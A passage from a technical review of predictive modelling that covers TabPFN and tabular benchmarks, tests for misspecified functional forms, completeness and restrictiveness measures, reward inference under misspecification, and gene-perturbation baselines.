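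*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky et al., 2025) describes BEAST-GB, a model that combines a psychological theory with machine learning to predict how often people choose one gamble over another. According to the theory, BEAST, people combine an estimate of each gamble's expected value with a few mentally simulated outcomes. Some of these simulations are distorted, for example by treating all outcomes as equally likely. BEAST-GB gives boosted trees a description of the gambles, features derived from the theory's assumptions, and BEAST's prediction.

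BEAST-GB won an open competition to predict such choices. On larger datasets, it also predicted better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models. The theory therefore helped even when there was a lot of data, and it also helped the model predict choices in new experiments. One likely reason is that BEAST's prediction already combines many properties of the gambles, so a tree can use that combination in a single split instead of reconstructing it from the raw properties.

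A feature taken from a theory helps only if it contains something that the learner would have had trouble finding. BEAST was designed for prediction, so the success of BEAST-GB does not show that every theory's features would help. An analyst can check whether a theory's features help by fitting the same learner with and without them and comparing the errors on held-out data.

### Assumptions learned from synthetic datasets

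People specified the assumptions discussed so far, but a learner can also acquire assumptions from other datasets. TabPFN, for example, is a transformer trained on a very large number of synthetic tables, each with its own features and outcome. Given a real table, it predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) explains the training procedure. A generator draws a random recipe φ, which determines how the features arise and how the outcome depends on them. In the original TabPFN, some recipes were random neural networks and others were structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of a few other variables plus noise. The generator uses the recipe to produce a table, and the training program hides the outcomes in some of the rows. The network uses the complete rows, D,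 to calculate a probability distribution for each hidden outcome y given its features x. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to give the true outcomes a higher probability, and repeats the process with a new recipe.

With unlimited synthetic tables, a large enough network and successful optimisation, this procedure leads to the prediction

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ.

The right-hand side averages the predictions of all recipes. Each recipe's weight, p(φ | D), depends on how often the generator produces it and how well it fits the complete rows. The generator therefore acts as the prior. For example, if the generator produced only linear relations with normally distributed coefficients and normal noise of known variance, the network would learn to reproduce ridge regression, with the penalty set by the variances of the noise and the coefficients.

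Prediction is one calculation with fixed parameters, which Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) divides into three stages. The network first represents where each value lies in its column's distribution. It then condenses each row into a list of numbers. Finally, it compares the rows with known outcomes with one another, and each new row with those rows. For classification, the predicted probabilities are weighted averages of the known labels. This resembles kernel smoothing, except that the weights depend on the whole table and on a notion of similarity learned from synthetic data.

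Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) keeps the same overall design. It has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features. By default it averages eight predictions, each made after reordering the table. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much data the user needs, because training on the synthetic tables has already set them all.

### When real data fall outside the prior

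If the generator produced only linear relations, the network would predict roughly flat demand for the town after any number of days, because its prior would exclude curves. Suppose instead that one table in 1,000 followed the town's U-shaped curve and the rest followed the best flat line, all with the correct amount of noise. An ideal predictor would switch to the curve after about three days, since a typical day multiplies the odds in favour of the curve by about 17. A real network may not switch so quickly, because curves would be so rare in its training that fitting them poorly would add little to its loss.

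Baesens and colleagues warn that TabPFN's theoretical guarantees, including calibrated probabilities, apply only when the prior covers the real process. They are particularly concerned about credit data, because lenders often recover nearly all or nearly none of a defaulted loan, a pattern that may be rare in synthetic tables. Their experiments did not measure how far the real data lay from the prior, but TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, was off by less than 0.1 points on average, and CatBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, was 1.3 points too high. The generator or another part of the system could have caused TabPFN-3's error. A bank could recalibrate the probabilities, but only if it noticed the problem, which a measure of ranking accuracy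 would not reveal.

Pretraining on synthetic data does not guarantee good predictions. In the same study, the pretrained model Mitra explained 17% of the variance in loan losses, compared with 54% for TabPFN-3. Mitra's developers had mixed several types of generator to cover more kinds of data. The two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior.

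Comparing versions of TabPFN doesn't isolate the generator's effect either. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs adjusted the generator to produce more tables with many features, with categories that take many values, and with test rows from a different group than the training rows. The new version predicted better on real data of all three types, but Prior Labs had also changed how the network represents values and doubled the width of its main component. Retraining one network with several generators, and changing nothing else, would be a cleaner test.

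### Rankings on TabArena

TabArena is a public benchmark of 51 real datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. It rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system. As *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 91%, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. Because Elo measures only how often a method wins, TabArena also reports improvability, the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if it were replaced with the best method for each dataset.

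Prior Labs published the following results in September 2026. The boosted-tree packages and the conventional neural network, RealMLP, benefited from tuning and from averaging several fitted models. TabFM is a pretrained model from Google.

| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1,866 | 7.0% |
| TabFM | Pretrained | 1,780 | 6.1% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,474 | 14.3% |
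| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,394 | 16.1% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,352 | 17.1% |

TabPFN-3.5's Elo lead over LightGBM implies that it wins about 93% of their comparisons. TabFM has a lower Elo than TabPFN-3.5 but also a lower improvability. Prior Labs attributes most of a similar improvability gap between TabPFN-3.5 and an enhanced version of TabFM to two datasets that both methods predict almost perfectly, where tiny differences in error become large percentages.

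Linear models rank far below LightGBM. In the original results from *TabArena* (2025), tuned and averaged linear models had an Elo rating of 919 and an improvability of 31%, while LightGBM had a rating of 1,532. This gap implies that the linear models beat LightGBM in about 3% of comparisons. A method's Elo depends on which competitors are present, so ratings in the two tables are not directly comparable. LightGBM's rating fell by 128 points between the two tables as stronger competitors joined.

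TabPFN-3.5 has probably lost first place since September. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported a 109-entry leaderboard on which the pretrained models LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular were rated about 1,998 and 1,971. *TabAbax* (2026) gives Kumo-Tabular a similar rating of 1,957. Pretrained models from more than one company therefore lead boosted trees.

These rankings do not directly measure how much data the prior saves. TabPFN-3.5 leads the best boosted trees by 424 Elo points on the 36 datasets with up to 10,000 training rows and by 693 points on the 15 larger ones. If saving data fully explained the lead, it should be largest on the smallest datasets. The model's advantage in improvability is about 9 percentage points in both groups. Small test sets may explain part of the Elo difference, because they make the winner of each comparison more random, which narrows the gaps between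 ratings.

TabArena also has links to Prior Labs, the company whose model it ranked first. *Beyond IID* (2026) discloses that two of the benchmark's four maintainers are affiliated with the company. TabPFN is trained on synthetic data, so it cannot have memorized the test datasets, but developers can still choose a data generator by its results on a public benchmark. A comparison on other data by people who do not sell such a model is therefore useful.

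### An independent comparison on credit data

Baesens and colleagues compared pretrained models with older methods on 21 credit datasets, seven of them proprietary. In 14 datasets the task was to predict which borrowers would default, and in the other seven it was to predict the share of a defaulted loan that the lender would lose. The researchers tuned the older methods but used the pretrained models with default settings.

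For defaults, TabPFN-3 reached an average AUC of 0.764 and CatBoost, the best older method, 0.750. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Pretrained models had the highest AUC in 57 of 70 tests, so the difference was fairly consistent, though small. For loan losses, TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variance and CatBoost 49%.

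The researchers then tested the effect of sample size more directly by drawing samples of increasing size from the larger datasets. With 130 defaulted loans, TabPFN-3 explained 45% of the variance in losses, CatBoost 33% and linear regression 17%. Linear regression peaked at about 44% across samples of up to 4,600 loans, so TabPFN-3 explained as much with 130 loans as linear regression did at any size in that range. At 4,600 loans, TabPFN-3 explained 58% and CatBoost 55%, which reduced TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost from 12 percentage points to 3.

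| Borrowers in the sample | TabPFN-3 (AUC) | CatBoost (AUC) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.023 |
| 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.009 |

A useful soft preference would produce this shrinking lead, since the prior matters less as data accumulate. The true data saving is probably somewhat smaller than the experiment measured, because CatBoost ran with default settings in this part of the study. The loan-loss results are also averages over only four datasets.

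Rare outcomes have a similar effect to small samples. At a default rate of 15%, CatBoost had an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.716 for logistic regression. When the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, CatBoost's AUC fell to 0.683, below logistic regression's 0.689, while TabPFN-3 still had 0.718. With few defaulters to learn from, logistic regression's restrictive form became an advantage over boosted trees, but TabPFN-3's prior helped more.

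Results on medical data are less favourable to TabPFN. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared it with twelve older methods on twelve tasks, with between 788 and 139,528 patients, and found that established machine learning performed as well. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* put TabPFN and boosted trees, particularly CatBoost, together in the top group on eight hospital datasets. The lead on TabArena therefore may not carry over to a given field.

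### Which datasets favour which method

The best-supported reasons to prefer a conventional method are a large dataset and test rows from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. *Beyond IID* compared eleven methods on 142 datasets, including some whose test rows came from new groups or later dates. Pretrained models were significantly better than all the others on half of the datasets and at least matched the best conventional method on another 20%. When several dataset properties were analyzed together, only having more than 100,000 training rows and having test rows from new groups predicted a worse rank for the best pretrained model. Pretrained models also did badly on data from later dates, but mostly because those datasets were larger. Of them, 57% had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest.

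As data accumulate, an ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior covers the true relation would lose its advantage over other methods, but it would not become less accurate than they are. The declining influence of the prior therefore cannot by itself explain the poor results on large tables. If a pretrained model does predict worse than other methods there, either its prior does not cover the true relation or its network approximates the ideal calculation badly for large tables.

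Newer models have reduced the gap. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on the same benchmark and matches the best conventional methods on new groups in tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned neural networks still lead on the large tables. For some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models the group identifier, which the benchmark's usual procedure removes, so those results are not strictly comparable with the others.

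Within TabArena, nobody has found a reliable rule for choosing between types of model. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of dataset properties, including size, missing values and correlations between features. None was reliably associated with the difference in performance between neural networks and trees. One was associated with the difference between pretrained and conventional models, but it did not help predict which type would do better on a dataset left out of the analysis. With 51 datasets and so many candidate properties, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. It could not have detected effects of very large tables or new groups, because TabArena contains neither.

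Herre and colleagues compared two pretrained models and found that TabPFN-2.6 tended to do better when features carried independent information, while TabICLv2 tended to do better when features were largely redundant. They confirmed this in an experiment with three informative features. Adding many independent, irrelevant features hurt TabICLv2 more than TabPFN-2.6, and making those added features near-copies of one another removed most of TabICLv2's disadvantage. Pretrained models can thus have different inductive biases even when their developers intend them for the same range of problems.

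*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and an earlier TabPFN on a larger collection of 3,030 datasets, and again no type of model dominated. It used default settings, which handicaps methods that depend on tuning, and ran TabPFN on only 1,815 of the datasets because of that model's size limits. The result is therefore weak evidence about current pretrained models, but it agrees with the finding of *Beyond IID* that conventional methods still win on a substantial minority of datasets. Cross-validation remains a better guide to choosing a model for a particular dataset than the dataset's general properties, provided the held-out rows resemble the cases the model will predict.

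## How to detect a wrong functional form

To check for a wrong functional form, an analyst can test for patterns in the model's residuals or estimate how much of the predictable variation the model captures. Neither method shows whether the model is right about things nobody observes, such as a person's preferences. Cross-validation error alone is not enough to show whether the form is wrong, because the better of two models may still be misspecified, and a large held-out error may be entirely noise.

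### Adding powers of the fitted values

If a linear model is correct, adding nonlinear functions of its features can improve its predictions only by chance. The econometrician James Ramsey published the Regression Equation Specification Error Test (RESET) in 1969 to check whether a model meets this condition.

1. Fit the linear model, which has p coefficients, to n cases and calculate the fitted value ŷ for each case.
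2. Fit a second model with the same features plus ŷ² and ŷ³.
3. From the two sums of squared residuals, RSS₁ and RSS₂, calculate F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2] / [RSS₂/(n − p − 2)].
4. Reject the linear model if F is larger than a correct model would produce in 95% of samples.

The powers of ŷ stand in for squares and products of the features. In the earlier example with the regression function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, the fitted value is close to x₁ + x₂. Its square is 2 + 2x₁x₂, so adding this one term supplies the missing product. With 20 features, RESET adds two coefficients, while a full set of squares and pairwise products would add 210.

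A test that adds only ŷ² can easily miss an interaction between features that have no effect on their own, because ŷ² weights each product by the linear coefficients of its features. Suppose the outcome is x₃ + x₁x₂ plus noise, where the features are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The fitted value is close to x₃, whose square is always 1. ŷ² varies only because x₁ and x₂ get small nonzero coefficients by chance, and little of that variation comes from x₁x₂. An analyst who adds ŷ² and tests at the 5% level will reject the linear model in only about 8% of samples, even very large ones, although the missing product makes up half of the predictable variation. Adding x₁x₂ itself would readily reveal the problem.

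A rejection also reveals little about what is wrong, because a significant ŷ² term can come from a curved effect of one feature or from an interaction between two.

### Comparing the model with a smoother

A test that adds particular terms to a model can detect only the errors those terms represent. In *Testing Parametric Regression Specifications with Nonparametric Regression*, Shalizi (2024) recommends comparing the parametric model with a nonparametric learner, which can detect many kinds of systematic error.

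1. Fit the parametric model and record its average squared residual.
2. Fit a nonparametric learner, such as a kernel smoother with a bandwidth chosen by cross-validation, and record its average squared residual.
3. Subtract the smoother's figure from the parametric model's to get D.
4. Simulate new outcomes from the fitted parametric model, keeping the same inputs and adding random noise of the estimated size.
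5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the simulated data, choosing the bandwidth afresh.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, say b. The p-value is (1 + the number of simulated values larger than D)/(1 + b).

A smoother usually fits the training data more closely than a parametric model, even when the parametric model is correct, so the simulations are needed to show how much closer a fit to expect in that case.

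Shalizi generated 300 points from the curve log(1 + x), for x between 0 and 3, with a noise standard deviation of 0.15. A straight line explained 81% of the variance and looked adequate. Its average squared residual was 0.0311, compared with 0.0240 for the smoother, so the difference, D, was about 0.007. None of 200 simulated datasets produced a D that large, so the p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. When he generated the data from a straight line instead, D was 0.0013 and the p-value was 0.14, so the test gave no reason to reject the line.

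The test can detect only the patterns that the smoother picks up. With many inputs, a smoother needs far more data, so the test loses power. Shalizi suggests an additive model as the flexible alternative in that case. This makes curvature easier to detect, but the test can then miss interactions entirely. A greedy tree can also miss them if the interacting features have no effect individually.

The p-value also depends on how realistic the simulated noise is. Shalizi's code draws normal noise with the same variance at every input. If the real noise is much larger at some inputs than at others, D may fall outside the simulated range even though the functional form is correct.

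### Why a significant error may not matter

Both tests ask whether the approximation error differs detectably from zero, and the answer depends on the sample size as well as on the error. The town's electricity demand shows how much. Suppose an analyst has data from only part of the temperature range, fits a straight line, and tests it by adding a squared term. (With one feature, this is equivalent to RESET with ŷ² alone.)

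| Temperatures | Days | Line's approximation error | Chance of rejecting the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 °C | 10 | 8.9 | 35% |
| 25–35 °C | 45 | 0.6 | 16% |
| 25–35 °C | 350 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 25–35 °C | 10,000 | 0.6 | nearly 100% |

Between 20 °C and 40 °C, the line adds more than a third to the noise of 25, but with ten days of data the test usually fails to reject it. Between 25 °C and 35 °C, the line adds only about 2%, which few users would notice, but with 10,000 days the test almost always rejects it. Shalizi warns that a high p-value may mean either that the model is close to the truth or that there are too few data to tell.

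The test also does not show which model to use for prediction. In the narrow range, the quadratic starts to predict better than the line at about 45 days, but at that point the test would still fail to reject the line in five samples out of six. An analyst who kept the line until a test rejected it would therefore often keep it too long.

The mismatch reverses when the alternative has many parameters. In the example with ten binary features and a noise variance of 1, the linear model has an approximation error of 0.1. With two observations for each of the 1,024 combinations, an F-test against the full table rejects the linear model about 90% of the time. The rejection is correct, but at that sample size the table's error beyond noise is about five times the linear model's. Held-out error is therefore a better basis than the F-test for choosing between them. The rejection is still useful because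 it shows that the linear model misses some structure, which a pairwise model or a penalized table may be able to learn.

### Completeness

A measure of how much the misspecification matters has to separate approximation error from noise. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

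The baseline is a naive rule, such as predicting the overall average. Under squared error, the lowest achievable error is the noise variance, which is the error of the regression function. A completeness of 0 means the model predicts no better than the baseline, and 1 means no other rule based on the same inputs would predict better. The figures below are for the town, with unlimited data and temperatures from 0 °C to 40 °C.

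| Rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average (baseline) | 167.2 | 0% |
| Best straight line | 167.2 | 0% |
| Best V-shaped curve centred on 20 °C | 33.9 | 94% |
| Quadratic | 25.0 | 100% |

Completeness depends on which inputs occur and which features are available. Between 25 °C and 35 °C, the straight line is 98% complete. Adding the day of the week as a feature reduces the lowest achievable error over the full temperature range from 25 to about 12. The completeness of the quadratic in temperature then falls from 100% to 92%, even though its predictions have not changed.

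Completeness therefore helps an analyst decide what to improve. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains that when completeness is low, the analyst needs a better formula with the same inputs. When completeness is close to 1 and the error is still large, only new inputs can help much.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues applied this to 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students. Each student reported a certainty equivalent, the sure payment they considered as good as the lottery. Predicting that everyone values a lottery at its average payout gave a squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, in which people value money nonlinearly, reduced this to 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory, in which they also distort probabilities, reduced it to 67.38. A table of the average response to each lottery had an error of 65.58, so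 prospect theory was 95% complete and expected utility theory 11%. Most of the remaining error came from differences between people, which no formula based on the lottery alone could predict.

A model can also have a lower raw error on one dataset than on another because the first is easier to predict. A model of how people play unfamiliar games predicted the wrong move 49% of the time in one set of games and 44% in another. The lowest achievable error rates were 41% and 34%, and the model's completeness was almost the same in both sets, at 68% and 67%.

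The error of a table of averages approximates the lowest achievable error only if the data contain many observations for every combination of inputs. Otherwise, researchers use the error of a flexible learner instead. If the learner predicts less accurately than the best possible rule, every model looks more complete than it is, and a model that predicts better than the learner has a completeness above 1.

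### Restrictiveness

A model can be nearly complete because it describes the world well, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues noted that their lottery results could not distinguish these explanations for prospect theory. Restrictiveness, which Fudenberg, Gao and Liang introduced later, helps to do so. It measures how badly a model fits synthetic data:

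restrictiveness = E[distance from f to the model's best fit] / E[distance from f to the baseline].

Here f is a randomly generated prediction rule. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can reproduce every such rule, and 1 means it does no better than the baseline.

In the ten-feature example, a rule has 1,023 coefficients besides the intercept. Suppose the researcher draws each of them independently from the same distribution and measures squared distance, with a constant prediction as the baseline. The linear model can match ten of the coefficients but misses the other 1,013, so its restrictiveness is 1,013/1,023, or 0.99. The same calculation gives 0.95 for the pairwise model and 0 for the full table.

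If the linear model were 90% complete on real data, that would be strong evidence that the real effects are close to additive, because the model would have failed on nearly all the synthetic rules. The full table would be 100% complete whatever the true relation was, so its success would not be evidence about the relation's form. A model that fits neither the synthetic nor the real data is restrictive but wrong.

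Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extended the measure to methods with no explicit formula. They gave each method n noise-free observations from a synthetic rule and measured the error of the rule it returned. They first applied this to lotteries, using synthetic rules that valued each lottery between its two prizes and never valued it less when either prize, or the probability of the larger one, rose. In one language-model workflow, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked to write a prediction program without running any code. In another, it could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds.

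| Method | Restrictiveness, n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, two parameters | 0.586 | 0.584 | 0.582 |
| Language model without code | 0.167 | 0.328 | 0.389 |
| Prospect theory, three parameters | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Language model with code | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| TabPFN (version 2) | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

All five methods had similar completeness on real valuations, with TabPFN as the benchmark. The two language-model workflows scored 0.988 and 0.989, although at n = 100 one was 13 times as restrictive as the other. The two-parameter version of prospect theory, which omits a parameter for general optimism or pessimism, rules out far more than the other methods and still predicts about as well. An automated system that searched over machine-learning scripts was flexible but less accurate, with a restrictiveness of 0.044 and a completeness of 0.742.

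A flexible workflow can still produce a simple formula. The language model with code used formulas of the same general type as prospect theory for only 10% of the synthetic datasets, but for all ten subsets of the real data that the researchers fitted it to. This is further evidence that this type of formula suits the real valuations, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the valuations are public and may have been in the language model's training data.

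A workflow can also be highly restrictive because it fails to learn from the data. In a second application, on consumers' choices among products, the language model without code had a restrictiveness of 0.871. Only one of its 200 programs successfully estimated parameters from the data, and most relied on fixed or default values. Restrictiveness also depends on the synthetic rules, although the ranking of 14 methods on the lottery task barely changed when the researchers generated the rules differently.

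### What held-out accuracy cannot show

The product-choice application also shows how a model can get better at predicting market shares but worse at estimating how buyers would switch between products if prices changed. Economists fit models to market shares partly to learn about this switching. A cross-price elasticity measures it as the percentage change in one product's share when another's price rises by 1%. Fudenberg, Gao and You simulated the markets, so they knew the true elasticities. The table gives each model's error relative to the baseline's, after fitting to the shares in 100 markets of 24 products.

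| Model | Error in shares | Error in cross-price elasticities |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 0.183 | 0.267 |
| Nested logit | 0.173 | 0.392 |
| Mixed logit | 0.140 | 0.416 |
| TabPFN | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Language model with code | 0.026 | 0.106 |

Multinomial logit assumes that buyers who leave a product spread over the alternatives in proportion to the alternatives' shares. Nested and mixed logit relax this assumption and predict shares better, but their estimates of how buyers switch are worse. An analyst with real data would see only the better share predictions. Ranking the three economic models by the accuracy of their share predictions reverses their ranking by the accuracy of their elasticities. Predictive accuracy is still some guide to elasticities, because the flexible methods did better on both measures.

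Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives a general argument for why this happens. Many models explain an outcome through a hidden quantity, such as a shopper's utility for each drink. The analyst chooses the parameters that best predict the purchases, then uses them to infer the utilities. Given enough data, the inferred distribution of utilities will be correct if the model is correctly specified, but if it is misspecified, the fitting procedure adjusts the hidden quantity in whatever way improves the predictions.

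In Steinhardt's example, shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. If a recorded feature correlates with temperature, the model may attribute the preference to that feature. Its utility estimates may instead become less certain for everyone, or move closer together for different drinks, so that random variation can explain why shoppers switch between them. Each adjustment helps predict purchases but distorts the inferred utilities, so they may not correspond to what shoppers want.

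Steinhardt and Evans give a starker example, in which someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about how the person pursues it may predict fewer, in which case choosing the more accurate model means choosing the wrong motive. They acknowledge that finer details of the person's behaviour might reveal the goal. But the model closer to the underlying mechanism does not always predict better, they note, because in language modelling, simple models of word sequences had long predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

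A commenter on Steinhardt's post objects that a capable learner would stop fitting a line to an obvious parabola and try other curves until one fit. This objection is good when the data contradict the model, as they do for the town's electricity demand, but weaker for the boring task, where the observations hardly distinguish the two motives.

Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones that an intervention would create. For instance, paying the person to stop the task would soon show whether enjoyment or ambition motivates them. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes most of those situations.

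### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does. A reward function represents the agent's preferences by assigning a number to each step from one state to another. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. To infer the reward from the policy, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the reward produces the policy.

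Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how a wrong behavioural model can mislead a learner. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. One learner assumes that she chooses optimally, apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she does the task, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to about where it started. A learner that allows for people giving extra weight to immediate costs never infers that she doesn't care about the task.

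*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which errors leave the learner's conclusions correct for three standard behavioural models, assuming unlimited data. The optimality model assumes that the agent takes only the best actions. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that it takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the total reward it can expect after that action and β sets how consistently it picks better actions. The maximal causal entropy model assumes that it trades reward against keeping its actions varied, with a weight α on variety. The table shows which errors are harmless.

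| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α |
| Optimality | None | None |

The Boltzmann-rational result is encouraging because it means a learner can find out what would be best for people without knowing how error-prone they are or the exact pattern of their errors, provided people choose the best action more often than any other. Procrastinators such as Alice do not meet this condition.

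All three models fail if the learner is wrong about how actions change the state or has the wrong discount rate, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a small mistake of either kind can have large consequences. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the mistake, no learner based on these models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. A year earlier, Skalse and Abate had proved that the models fail under a strict standard that required exactly the right best policies, but had presumed that a small mistake would have small consequences.

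Suppose an agent gains 90 points for entering a certain state and loses 100 for leaving it on the next step. At a discount rate of 0.9, the later loss counts as 90 today, so the detour has no net value and does not affect behaviour. A learner that assumes 0.9 therefore cannot tell whether the agent's reward function includes these amounts. If the true rate is 0.91, the detour loses one point. With 90,000 and 100,000 points, it still has no net value at 0.9 but loses 1,000 points at 0.91, which could outweigh everything else the agent cares about. The amounts can grow without limit and still not affect behaviour at the assumed rate, so a tiny error in the rate can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences.

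Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the predicted behaviour can correspond to large errors in the reward, for any behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 that values one option 0.01 above another chooses it 50.25% of the time. If the preference were reversed, the agent would choose that option 49.75% of the time, which is almost the same behaviour. This result seems less worrying than the one about discount rates, since an agent with such weak preferences loses little if the learner gets them backwards.

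These theorems rule out guarantees that hold for all possible reward functions, but they do not show that typical errors are large. A learner biased toward small or simple rewards would not normally infer payments of 90,000 and 100,000 points that cancel out. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward. That condition is another assumption about functional form, and it may not be possible to check it from the behaviour alone.

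Results are more favourable in narrower settings. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learners that infer rewards from people's choices between pairs of action sequences. When the learner's model of how the world changes is inexact, the error in the learned reward has an explicit extra term that depends on how inaccurate the learner's beliefs about the state are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them.

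Improving the behavioural model takes evidence beyond the behaviour the learner is trying to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations cannot reliably infer both the reward and the behavioural model from the same actions. Direct evidence about how people choose can help. For example, a common assumption is that people prefer whichever of two short action sequences earns more reward. Knox and colleagues, whose work is described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), found that people's judgments fitted better with a comparison of how far each sequence fell short of the best available choices.

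## Simple against flexible models on real data

Simple models often predict real outcomes about as well as flexible ones. This can happen because the simple form is close to the regression function, because the outcome is mostly noise, or because the flexible model has too little data to find the structure that the simple one misses. Well-known examples come from research on gene activity, life outcomes and clinical risk, and the cause is not the same in each. Such ties are not universal, however, and linear models rank low on TabArena.

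### Predicting the combined effect of two genes

Biologists can perturb a gene, meaning raise or lower its activity in a cell, and measure how the activity, or expression, of thousands of other genes changes. Even 100 genes form 4,950 pairs, so testing every pair is rarely practical, and researchers want to predict the effects of perturbing the untested pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. Five were foundation models, already trained on large collections of single-cell data, though three of these were not designed for this task.

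The data came from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then used them to predict gene expression for the other 62 pairs. They did this for five random splits and measured how far each prediction was from the observed expression of the 1,000 most active genes.

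The main simple rule adds the two single effects:

ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control),

where each y is a list of average expression levels on a logarithmic scale. Adding logarithms means multiplying effects, so if raising A doubles the expression of some gene and raising B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase. The rule has no parameters to fit and ignores the 62 training pairs. Even so, all seven models had substantially larger errors, and the overall result was the same for other error measures and other sets of genes. The researchers had also asked the models' developers to review their code, in case they were using a model badly.

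The additive rule is still misspecified. Of the 124,000 possible interactions (124 pairs times 1,000 measured genes), 5,035 (4%) stood out from the additive expectation. A model counted as predicting an interaction when its prediction differed from the additive one by more than a threshold, and every threshold was tried. No model found the interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change from the control cells.

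That rule can find interactions because its prediction differs from the additive one wherever the two single effects have a large sum. It is sometimes right, because some pairs have less effect than the sum, a pattern called buffering. Buffering made up 2.3% of all cases, while the pair's effect exceeded the sum in 0.6%. The deep-learning models also predicted mostly buffering, and for most genes some of them gave nearly the same prediction whatever the perturbation.

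The result was similar when the models had to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that no training experiment had perturbed. None consistently beat a small linear model, or even the average of all training perturbations. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) attributes the average's success to the fact that perturbed cells tend to resemble each other, apart from the targeted gene itself. The most accurate method in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' test was a linear model that also used perturbation measurements from another dataset, so relevant data helped more than a flexible functional form.

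### The dispute about error measures

Some researchers blame the error measures when deep-learning models appear no better than simple baselines. Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argue that a useful measure should clearly separate a good prediction from an uninformative one. In their tests on 14 datasets, mean squared error often failed to do this, while measures that used ranks or gave some genes more weight did better. On those measures, deep-learning models beat the average, the no-change rule and linear baselines.

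This objection is stronger against the no-change rule and the average than against the additive rule, which is informative because it uses the measured effects of both genes. Miller and colleagues report that even on their preferred measures, deep-learning models outperform the additive rule only in some cases.
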